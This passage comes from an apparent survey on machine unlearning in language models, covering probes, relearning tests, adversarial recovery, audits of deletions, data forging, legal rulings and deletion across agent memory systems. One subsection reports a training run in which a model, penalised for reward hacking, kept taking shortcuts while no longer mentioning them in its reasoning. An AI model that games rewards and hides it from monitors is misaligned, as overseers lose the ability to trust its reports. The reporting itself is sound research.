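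Kaleem also tried measuring how far the hidden states moved during unlearning, which takes less compute. The rule accepted a removal as specific if the hidden states for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. This rule failed on known cases. On GPT-2 Small, it rejected LEACE, a procedure that provably erases everything a linear probe could read. On Qwen3, it accepted a model whose knowledge had only been suppressed and whose first 27 layers were unchanged, so the distance a hidden state moves doesn't show what information it has lost.

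A software error can also look like forgetting. In an earlier version of the study, Kaleem's code padded short prompts in a way that shifted the positions of the words. For one person, this lowered the probability the model assigned to the right city from 99.9% to 2%. Because of the error, the original model appeared to recall only 38% of the facts to be forgotten, when it could in fact recall all of them. An engineer could easily mistake such low scores after unlearning for success, so it is worth running the same code on the original model first.

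### When probes and relearning disagree

Having shown that the internal tests can detect hidden facts, Kaleem applied them to ordinary unlearning, with no frozen layers. The AUROC values for Qwen3 were:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at layer 21 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe at the last layer | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

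There is strong evidence that RMU hid the knowledge rather than removing it. Probes recovered no more from the RMU model's hidden states than from those of a model that was never taught the facts, yet the RMU model relearned the cities about as readily as the suppressed models did. An auditor using only probes would have concluded that the facts were gone.

Kaleem writes that the NPO model relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them. The AUROC values don't support a claim that strong, because they are no higher for relearning than for the last-layer probe. Kaleem also placed each result on a scale from 0 (the never-taught model) to 1 (the original model), where NPO scores 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning but only 0.01 to 0.11 for the probe at layer 21. Kaleem concedes that the scale becomes unstable for relearning when its end points are close together, and RMU's score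 of 3.2 suggests that they were. The relearning test also used only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much its results vary by chance. On GPT-2 Small, relearning gave 0.69 and 0.61 for two NPO runs, while probes gave between 0.52 and 0.61. These results make it likely that NPO left some of the knowledge in the model, but they don't show how much.

Kaleem suggests that the tests disagree because the unlearned weights may still be close to the original ones. A short training run can then return to the old solution, even though probes can no longer find the answer in the hidden states. This fits Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean, in which a fine-tuned model's outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model never taught Korean, but it relearned Korean much faster. Developers therefore can't confirm that knowledge was removed just by checking that probe accuracy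 has dropped to chance.

These results all come from two very small models and single-token facts. Kaleem's suppressed models also cover only one way of hiding knowledge, which leaves everything below a certain layer intact. A test that detects this kind of hiding may miss knowledge scattered across the network.

### Answers that are too improbable

Measuring the probability of the forgotten answer flagged every unlearned model that Kaleem tested, including those that passed the probes. A model that was never taught a person's birth city should not systematically give the true city a lower probability than other cities, but losses like NPO's keep pushing that probability down.

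On GPT-2 Small, the never-taught model gave the right city an average log probability of −9 (about 1 in 8,000). After NPO, the average was −33 (about 1 in 200 trillion) in one run and −36 in another. On Qwen3, the average was 8 lower than the never-taught model's after RMU and 23 to 46 lower after NPO. The AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, so the never-taught model nearly always gave the right city a higher probability than the unlearned model did.

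Part of the drop is general damage. NPO also lowered the log probability of the right city by 10 to 17 for the control people, although no model had learned anything about them. For the forgotten people, it fell by a further 8 to 10 on GPT-2 Small and 13 to 32 on Qwen3, and only this further drop shows that they were targeted.

Such a drop can reveal what the operator wanted to hide. Suppose someone suspects that a model was trained on a patient's diagnosis and can read its output probabilities for a dozen diseases. If one disease is trillions of times less probable than the rest, it is the obvious guess. The diagnosis would be better hidden if the model's probabilities resembled those of a model that was never trained on it.

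The measurement can be made without access to the weights, but it requires a comparison model that was never taught the facts. It also detects only methods that push the probability past that model's level. If NPO had stopped exactly at that level, the unlearned model would have passed even if its weights still held the facts.

Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung's figure of 2.82 as an example of overshooting, but it has the opposite sign because the forgotten answers were still too probable on new wordings. Yang and Yeung also found overshooting, but in a different comparison, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the retrained model's.

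### Testing without a retrained model

When no never-taught model is available, Yang and Yeung propose comparing the forgotten facts with new made-up facts of the same kind, which the model never learned. For each fact, they compare the unlearned model's loss with that of the base model, which had learned neither set. If the unlearned model's loss relative to the base model's is lower on the forgotten facts than on the new ones, the unlearned model still knows something about the forgotten facts. The method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. A company would have one for data it added by fine-tuning, but not for the original training data.

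The number of comparison facts matters more than one might expect. The test ranks all the facts by their change in loss and asks how likely it is that the forgotten ones would end up at the bottom by chance. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ new ones, the smallest possible p-value is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. But an engineer who checks 20 unlearned versions at once needs a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to reject any of them, so this test would pass every version, however much knowledge it retained. With 16 new facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, which is low enough. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, the number of rejected versions rose from 0 to 498 out of 820. Writing a dozen more comparison facts takes almost no effort and doesn't affect the model.

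In a separate check on models with known contents, the test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44. Passing the test is still weak evidence that knowledge was removed, because only 28% of the versions that passed were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. A dishonest provider can also defeat tests based only on outputs.

When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the loss on a single fact changed by 0.93 or less in nine cases out of ten, so differences smaller than this between an unlearned and a retrained model mean little. They also tried fixed thresholds for damage to retained facts and for the effects of relearning, but the retrained model met all of them in only one of 45 cases. A score therefore needs a comparison, because a fixed threshold can fail even a model that has nothing to forget.

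### Recovering answers from models that had passed

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial prompts could draw forgotten answers out of models that scored well on standard tests. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the smallest TOFU split, which has 40 questions about two authors. Microsoft Research's summary *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (end of November 2026) describes the finding as a gap between knowledge looking forgotten and resisting recovery. The fourth method in the table, AltPO, also trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

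| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Three of the four methods had a forget quality above 0.91, yet adversarial prompts seemed to recover nearly as much from models unlearned with them as from the model without unlearning. But high forget quality is easy to achieve with only 40 questions. Gupta and colleagues also report no recovery rate for a never-taught model, which would be an important control, although they used such a model to calculate forget quality.

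A model that was never taught these facts might have scored well above zero. The main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. The answer that he is male also counted as a leak. The AI judge that scored the responses accepted some inventions too. One model wrote that the author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this 0.739 out of 1, far above the 0.2 that counted as a recovery, even though a never-taught model produces the same sort of plausible invention.

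NPO lowered the recovery rate by 14.7 points, but the significance of this drop depends on the missing score for a never-taught model. The drop would be only about a sixth of the possible reduction if that model scored 0%, and more than four fifths if it scored 70%.

Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten of the judge's decisions, and that person agreed with seven. In the other three, the judge had counted two invented answers as leaks and missed one real leak, which it scored at 0.190. The researchers chose the ten examples for variety, so 70% isn't an estimate of the judge's accuracy. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924), but this doesn't establish that the judge was accurate, because a wrong answer that repeats the author's name and the form of the sentence also shares many words with the right one.

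Some of the recoveries are certainly real. One model correctly wrote that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and another repeated a long sentence about the second author's parents word for word. No model could have guessed these. The experiment therefore proves that a model can score high on forget quality and still retain knowledge it was meant to forget, but it does not prove that three quarters of the forgotten facts survived.

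Of 1,116 responses to ordinary questions translated into seven languages, only 33 overlapped enough with the right answer to count as leaks. German had the highest leak rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. Gupta and colleagues did not check their overlap threshold against human judgements, so the true rates could be higher.

### Behaviours that disappear only from the text

A model trained to drop a behaviour, like one trained to forget a fact, may stop showing it only where someone checks for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any product. The training penalised reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty also affected the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer.

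According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

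If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop therefore came mostly from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

In a comparable Google run where the training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. However, this was a single small run, and the rates may differ in larger models. The practical lesson for removing a behaviour is to measure it in what the model does and to keep at least one source of evidence out of the training.

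### When suppression is enough

Not every purpose requires removal. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model stops producing an output. At the middle level, the hidden states also carry less of the information, and at the highest, the model is equivalent to one that never had the data. The survey assigns a minimum level to each of five problems:

| Problem | Minimum level |
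|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | The model stops producing it |
| Memorised personal data | Weaker traces in the hidden states |
| False statements that the model invents | Weaker traces in the hidden states |
| Dangerous knowledge | Equivalent to never having had the data |
| Planted triggers for harmful behaviour | Equivalent to never having had the data |

Suppression is enough for copyrighted text because the usual complaint is that a model reproduces passages, which anyone can check from its outputs. Suppression would not satisfy a publisher who objects to the training itself.

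For dangerous knowledge, the survey's requirement is probably stricter than necessary in some cases. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to access. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, outsiders can't run the retraining that brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's. The company then only has to defend against prompts. But nobody can try every prompt, so developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists them. Deeb and Roger prefer removal partly because it would make that estimate unnecessary.

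The right test depends on what access people have to the model. If they can only query it, reworded questions and adversarial prompts match the actual risk, and what a probe can find matters less. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs a relearning test, preferably on knowledge the model learned in its original training.

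## Proving a deletion to an outside auditor

Developers who test their own model can inspect and retrain it, and they usually want to know the truth. Suppose the company tells Ruth Amsel that its model has unlearned her news page, and she asks a data protection authority to check. The authority can't assume that the company is honest, and it may only be able to send the model questions. It also has no never-taught model for comparison, and if the company supplied one, the authority would have to trust that model too. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) concludes that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical test of independence in the model's outputs instead.

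### Why weights can't prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even full access to a model's weights would not let an auditor confirm a deletion. Their argument starts from the fact that an ordinary training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and uses that average to update the weights. Different batches can therefore produce the same update. In a model with one weight, a batch with gradients of 3 and 5 has the same effect as a batch with gradients of 2 and 6, because both average 4.

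Suppose the first batch contains Amsel's page, the second doesn't, and both lead to the same weights. If every training step that used the page has a substitute like this, training without the page can produce the same model. Some definitions count a model as unlearned if training without the page could have produced its weights. Under those definitions, the company would have unlearned the page without doing anything.

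A training log doesn't prove the deletion, even if it lists the weights and the batch at every step and the auditor recomputes each step. The company has the real log, so it only needs to replace the batches that contain the page. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that only the procedure can define unlearning, and that the only auditable claim is that the company ran a particular procedure.

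Real batches rarely match exactly, but large ones come close because averaging cancels the differences between examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one example's gradient, the average over $b$ examples lies at least $\varepsilon$ away from the overall mean with a probability of at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. In a test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues drew random batches of 1,000 and kept the one that best reproduced the real step. The resulting weights differed from the real ones by about 0.000001.

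### How well forging works

One objection is that exact unlearning is defined by comparing probability distributions. The ordinary training algorithm would almost never draw the forged batches, so the possibility of forging does not make the distributions equal. Thudi and colleagues answer that a company could choose its batches with probabilities that make the distributions match. But this would be a different training algorithm. Their argument is convincing about what a single set of weights can prove, but it doesn't make unlearning meaningless, and they don't claim that it undoes all earlier progress.

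The other, practical objection comes from *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024), which compared forging errors with the small differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a training step. The honest differences arise because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order. In standard 32-bit arithmetic on the same hardware, they were at most about a millionth. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than that.

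Replacing one example in a large batch was easier. The error was then about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest difference, and in one low-precision number format it was sometimes no larger than that difference. However, the forger has to succeed at every step that used the record, including early steps, where gradients are large and good substitutes are hard to find.

An auditor must also decide how much error to allow. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would allow none, because a program can give identical results when it is rerun with the same random seeds on the same hardware. Suliman and colleagues confirmed this for the digit network, but found differences of up to a millionth on another type of processor. An auditor who allowed errors of only a hundred-millionth would reject an honest company that had used different hardware, but one who allowed a millionth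 would accept errors as large as those Thudi and colleagues reported for their forgeries of the same kind of network.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that suitable substitutes are rare. For a wide class of models, the volume of data points whose gradients lie within $\varepsilon$ of the target shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of values that describe a data point and $r$ depends on the model. With $d = 10$ and $r = 2$, requiring a match ten times closer makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. A forger would therefore need unnatural data, which an auditor with access to the batches could detect.

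The proof assumes that data points come from a smooth distribution, so it doesn't cover datasets with duplicates. If the company's data contains a dozen copies of Amsel's page, each copy is a perfect substitute for the others.

### Membership tests

A membership test typically checks whether the model is more confident about a record than about similar records that were not in its training data. The auditor needs the model's output probabilities and some records for comparison. The result for a single record is often unclear, and the company controls the outputs that the test depends on.

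*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership tests to check an unlearning method rather than a single deletion. The auditor sets aside several batches of data and chooses half at random. The company trains a model on the chosen batches and then unlearns them, and the auditor tries to tell from the final model which batches were chosen. After many repetitions, the auditor's success rate gives a lower bound on the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of certified removal.

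There are six ways to choose two of four batches, so a blind guess is right 17% of the time. If the method's $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and its $\delta$ is zero, no test can be right more than 20% of the time on average. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 instead, the limit is 60%. An auditor who was right 90% of the time over many runs would disprove both claims.

Tests on small images and Shakespeare's text found no violations of the guarantees for noisy fine-tuning and a second certified method, but this doesn't prove that the guarantees hold. For methods without guarantees, such as gradient ascent, the lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was often above 50, which is far too high for a meaningful guarantee. The main analysis covers only $\delta = 0$, and Koloskova is also one of the developers of noisy fine-tuning.

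The audit requires the company to let the auditor run training and unlearning many times, and to disclose the starting weights and the order of the data. That is realistic for a small classifier, but not for a large language model. The company could also run a sound procedure for the auditor and a cheaper one on the model it sells.

### Records planted by the data owner

People who expect to request a deletion can mark some of their records before they hand them over. For example, a photographer could add a faint pattern to 30 pictures and give them all the same wrong label. A model trained on them learns to connect the pattern with the label. After the deletion, the photographer submits new pictures with the pattern and counts how often the model still gives that label.

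This method needs only ordinary queries, without a comparison model that was never trained on the data, because the photographer knows how rarely an unaffected model would make that mistake. The photographer has to add the marks before training, so the method can't help Amsel, who didn't write the news page and had no reason to expect a problem. The marked data is also doctored, so an honest company might have good reasons to filter it out.

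Sarmasarkar and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can defeat such checks. The marks are meant to have an unusually strong effect, so the provider can look for it. If the provider removes only that effect, it passes the photographer's test even though the pictures still influence the model.

### Proof that a procedure was run

If only the procedure can define unlearning, the most direct evidence is proof that the company followed that procedure. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the company first publishes commitments, cryptographic fingerprints that fix the dataset and the model without disclosing them. After a deletion request, the company retrains without the record, publishes a commitment to the new model, and proves that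 this model came from the committed data minus the record.

Such a proof does not rule out forging, because the company may still choose batches that imitate the missing record. Wang and colleagues therefore select the batches with a verifiable random function, whose output anyone can check and the company can't influence. Random selection doesn't help with near-copies of the deleted record, which have the same effect in any batch. For these, the company must also prove how similar each record's update is to the deleted record's, so that the auditor can flag suspicious records, though somebody still has to decide what to do about them.

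Special hardware can serve the same purpose. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker. Wang and colleagues also note that this approach doesn't prevent forging by itself either.

The main obstacle to proofs of retraining is the amount of computation they require. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) instead proves the use of a much simpler method, which sets selected weights to zero and adjusts others to compensate. For an image transformer, the proof took about two hours and was about 400 megabytes. The paper reports that this is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining, which would mean that such verification takes over 2,000 years.

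In their setting, the provider asks its users' devices to remove something from their personal copies of a model, and each device proves to the provider that it complied. The same technique could let an outsider check a provider, but it would prove only that the provider carried out the prescribed step. If that step only hides the knowledge, as RMU seems to have done in Kaleem's experiment, even a valid proof would not show that the knowledge is gone. The auditor must also check that the model in service is the one the proof covers, and no proof of this kind can show that the provider has destroyed every copy of the old model.

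### Inspecting hidden states

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can make outputs look right without unlearning anything. They left systems' internal representations unchanged but gave their answers the features that auditors look for. These systems passed three output-based checks on average 97.0% of the time when the deletion request covered a whole class of images, and 97.7% when it covered individual images.

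Their own check compares hidden states in the original model and the supposedly unlearned one. For each forgotten image, it measures which units are active, how far the hidden state has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same, and how closely it resembles other images of its class. It takes the same measurements on retained images, since any further training moves hidden states a little. The model passes if at least two of the four measurements changed more for the forgotten images than chance would explain. The table compares this check with TAPE, the best of the others:

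| Request | Check | Genuine unlearning accepted | Deceptive systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | Hidden states | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Whole class | TAPE | 93.1% | 3.2% |
| Individual images | Hidden states | 94.9% | 99.8% |
| Individual images | TAPE | 89.8% | 2.3% |

The check's mean accuracies of 98.9% and 94.9% on genuine unlearning don't show that the data's influence was fully removed, because Zhou and colleagues counted every run of a recognised unlearning method as genuine, even if some influence remained. The check therefore detects that a company did something specific to the right records. Even when the company removed only three quarters of the images it should have before retraining, the check accepted the result in 84% of the whole-class cases and 65% of the others.

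The auditor needs both models, the forgotten images and some of the retained data. The check also assumes that the software reports the hidden states accurately and runs the model customers use. Zhou and colleagues tested the check only on image classifiers.

### Residues in models that had passed

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) looked for traces that remain after unlearning. Cosma and Finke applied four unlearning methods to small networks trained on ten tables of data, such as medical and banking records, and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. On average, every method passed the usual output tests. RULER's main score is based on how similar each record's hidden state in the unlearned model is to its hidden state in a retrained one. The score is the average similarity for the forgotten records minus the median similarity for the retained ones, so zero means the two groups match the retrained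 model equally well.

The score was significantly below zero in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and amount removed. The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.005 on a scale where identical states score 1. They also depend on comparing the forgotten records' average with the retained records' median. A few retained records matched the retrained model poorly, which pulled the retained group's average below its median by about as much as the gaps. The forgotten records were a random sample, so their average should be low for the same reason. When Cosma and Finke used averages for both groups, only 3 of the 12 results stayed significant in a simpler test, and 5 changed sign. They report that pairs of retrained models can reach a score of zero, but the 10 significant results are still weak evidence of leftover knowledge.

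The results for faces are more worrying. Cosma and Finke trained a network to classify 4,324 photographs of 158 people by gender, then tried to make it unlearn all the pictures of certain people. A second RULER score, which needs no retrained model, measures the distance from each forgotten picture to its nearest retained picture and ranks it among the same distances for retained pictures. A forgotten picture whose distance is typical should rank near 0.5.

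Before unlearning, the average rank was between 0.73 and 0.94. After gradient ascent or further training on the retained pictures, it was still between 0.70 and 0.91. SCRUB, another method, overshot the target of 0.5, reaching 0.24 when removing 1% of the pictures. Zhou and colleagues counted runs of SCRUB, among other methods, as genuine unlearning. No method brought the average rank to 0.5, but that may not be the right target, since retrained models also differed from it on some of the tables.

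Cosma and Finke found no way for an outsider to exploit the residues in a classifier that returns only its answers. They expect more risk where a service gives customers access to the hidden states, because someone could use them to identify a person. They also stress that RULER is not a test of legal compliance.

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies, for example, when the company no longer needs the data, when someone withdraws the consent on which the processing relied, or when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include processing needed for freedom of expression and information. The article doesn't mention models or unlearning. Another article requires the company to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's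 principles, so Amsel does not have to prove alone that the model still holds her data.

Much depends on whether a model contains personal data at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting that data and the risk of queries producing it, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, and can look at how well the model resists membership tests and attempts to extract training data.

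This standard is different from the never-taught model. Residues as small as those in the RULER tables would matter only if they made it possible to recover someone's data. An output filter may prevent extraction through queries but not from published weights. The opinion mentions unlearning as an option for a company when a person reports that a model has repeated their data, but doesn't specify which methods would be enough. If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is proportionate, the whole model.

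US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Similar orders followed against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which served in place of a technical test. Because the entire model had to be deleted, there was no need to measure how much of the data's influence remained.

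In California, an amendment in force since January 2025 clarifies that personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it. European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by Getty Images that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store the pictures. A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies. Blocking the lyrics in the output would leave those copies in place under the Munich court's reasoning, but under the London court's there would be nothing in the weights to remove.

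Other cases have ended without establishing what must be removed from a model. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but according to Xu and colleagues, a court set the decision aside after the company challenged it. In a 2025 settlement with book authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated book files, but not to delete any models. None of these cases depended on whether an unlearning method had worked, so a company can't learn from them what evidence would satisfy a court.

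## Keeping deletions and corrections in force across a deployed system

Even if an auditor establishes that a model has unlearned Ruth Amsel's news page, users of the company's assistant may still read that she was born in Lisbon. Besides running the model, the assistant might search an index of web pages, keep notes on what users tell it, call other software and cache answers to common questions. A copy of the page, or of an answer based on it, can survive in any of these places. The company also keeps changing the model, and a later version may give the old answer again.

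### One deletion request from start to finish

Xu and colleagues divide the handling of a deletion request into seven stages. For Amsel's request, they could look like this:

| Stage | What the company does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Checks that Amsel may make the request and agrees with her what it covers | The request is too vague |
| Scope | Lists the components that may hold the claim and marks those it can't inspect | A partner company has an unlisted copy |
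| Localize | Traces the page's content to index entries, users' notes, cached answers and backups | A summary repeats the claim in other words |
| Execute | Unlearns the page and deletes the stored copies | Some of the page's influence remains |
| Propagate | Rebuilds the index and clears the cache | An old copy of the index stays in service |
| Verify | Tests the whole assistant | Nobody tests one of the routes |
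| Maintain | Repeats the tests after later changes | The claim comes back |

If the company deletes the page before it clears the cache, the assistant keeps giving the cached answer in the meantime. A server that was offline during the deletion can restore the page when it reconnects. A partner's confirmation may prove only that the partner received the request.

For the verification stage, Xu and colleagues list six kinds of evidence. Efficacy means that the assistant no longer gives out the claim. Specificity means that it still answers correctly about closely related things, such as Amsel's brother Karl, and utility concerns how well it does its other work. Robustness means that the deletion withstands attempts to recover the claim, and persistence means that it survives later changes. Completeness means that the tests covered every component and route on the company's list. The claim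 has to stay gone on every route, under every kind of access and on every test date. Six routes, three kinds of access and four dates require 72 tests, and a missing test doesn't count as a pass.

Two studies that Xu and colleagues describe show why deleting information from one part of a system isn't enough. In an audit of chat memories, researchers deleted the original messages but left the summaries made from them, and could still recover about a fifth of the planted secrets with test questions. Rewriting the summaries halved that share, and deleting them reduced it to zero. Another study removed medical questions and answers from both a model and its memory. The assistant no longer retrieved any of the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly, though it may have answered some from general medical knowledge.

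Persistence and completeness are the least tested of the six. Xu and colleagues' review, which covers work up to late August 2026, compares the tests in nine studies in detail. Three of these studies partly tested whether a deletion lasted through later changes, two partly tested whether it reached every component, and none tested either fully.

### What an agent gives away

An agent is a model that works in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a database. For *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 of them to be forgotten. In each experiment, they put the secret details in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of texts or a database. They then asked the agent about these people and counted a leak if a secret detail appeared in its reasoning,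 tool calls, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer or a summary requested afterwards.

When the secrets were in the prompt, the texts or the database, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B leaked them on 22 to 86% of the questions. TOFU and MUSE, which test only the model, detected no leaks. Their results were correct because the weights didn't contain the secrets, and nobody had deleted anything in these runs. But the result shows that testing the model alone can't rule out leaks from the whole assistant. If a secret is in a database record, the obvious remedy is to delete that record.

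Filtering is a poor substitute for that. When Yu and colleagues applied a filter called StaR to the agent with the database, the share of questions on which the final answer contained the secret fell from 83.2% to 46.3%. The secret still appeared in the tool results on 85.7% of questions, compared with 85.5% before. Many products don't show tool results to users, but a company that logs them still holds the data.

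The summary made the biggest difference for secrets in the weights. An observer who read only the final answers found 15.2% of the secrets, and one who also requested a summary found 68.2%. Yu and colleagues then tried 20 published unlearning methods on three models, and none demonstrably removed the secrets. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed to complete at least half of its tasks properly. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, it had already failed half of the questions before unlearning.

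A different method came first on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B it was FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, with a score of 0.763 out of 1. The model that was never taught the data scored only 0.669, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't mean a model resembles it. On the other two models, a method that scrambles the person's name in the question scored above 0.9, more than any of the 20. But Yu and colleagues gave this method a perfect list of the people to be forgotten, and the secrets stayed in the weights.

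### Asking an assistant to forget

Users may also ask an assistant to forget something they told it earlier. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BEMULA, a benchmark that tests whether memory systems, which store notes between conversations, act on such requests. It contains 50 long dialogues in which invented users make 135 requests concerning 269 facts. A request may concern one fact, several facts, a whole category such as finances, a period of time, an outdated value or a conclusion the user never stated. Each dialogue also has a version without the requests, so a system gets no credit for forgetting a fact it never stored.

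The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three language models. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed none. The standard is very strict, because a system must correctly answer every question about a request and three more about facts it should keep, for an average of about 15 questions. A system that got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a fifth of the requests.

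The separate scores are more informative but also poor. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the system Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the facts when nobody asked it to forget them, but forgot only 8.5% when asked. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best overall result, forgetting 40.6% of the facts it was asked to forget and preserving 74.0% of those it should have kept.

Most of the systems had no way to act on the request. The simplest one stored it as another message, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. LangMem can delete notes during a conversation, but this function is off by default, and Xie and colleagues had to enable it. They didn't test deletion by an operator who edits the stored notes directly, which would probably work much better. A company should therefore connect the user's request to a delete command rather than rely on the memory system to interpret the conversation.

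Deleting a fact may not be enough if the assistant can still work it out from others. If its notes record that Amsel was born in the same city as her mother and that her mother was born in Lisbon, it can infer Amsel's birthplace without a separate note of it. In BEMULA, 13 requests concerned such conclusions, such as how long a user had lived at an address. A system could comply by deleting the underlying facts or by no longer drawing the conclusion.

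The benchmark also includes attacks that ask the assistant to combine its remaining notes. The best score against these was 37.4%, from a model that had the whole dialogue in its prompt and no memory system. An attack counted as withstood only if it had worked on the version of the dialogue without the request, so attacks that failed on both versions also lowered the score. For the same reason, Xie and colleagues overstate the leakage when they write that LangMem leaked the target in about two thirds of all attacks.

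### Many requests and later training

Updating the model for every request would be impractical, so *ICCU* (2026) assumes that operators collect requests and process them in rounds. Each round starts from the model produced by the previous one, so damage can build up. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B made accuracy on both forgotten and retained material fall rapidly within 25 successive requests.

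Methods that limit this damage may forget less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four consecutive unlearning requests on news articles from MUSE. With SimNPO, the score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1%. An added loss that keeps the hidden states of forgotten and retained texts apart reduced this decline to 3.0%, but the forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604. After four requests, the combined scores were close, at 0.460 without the added loss and 0.489 with it.

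Material that an operator has removed can also come back when the model unlearns something else. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) calls this forgetting reversal. In *CATA* (2026), accuracy on several classes dropped after their removal and partly recovered by the end of the sequence of removals. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) found that the model tended to relearn earlier content over three requests with a version of gradient ascent, but not with the paper's own method. This may happen because unlearned weights stay close to the original ones, which is the explanation Kaleem suggested for relearning.

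The most useful evidence for an operator comes from image generators. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) tracked deleted images through 30 further deletions. All of them had passed a test right after their own deletion, but some later returned, and these had typically been easier to recover from the start. Testing how easily each image can be recovered right after its deletion could therefore help an operator decide which deletions to watch most closely. It is less clear whether this would also work for language models.

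Ordinary fine-tuning poses a similar risk. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training an unlearned model on harmless data can bring back forgotten content, and identified syntax as a hidden cause. If that holds generally, fine-tuning the assistant on thousands of sentences of the form "X was born in the city of Y" might revive "Lisbon" even if none of them mentions Amsel.

### Compression to fewer bits

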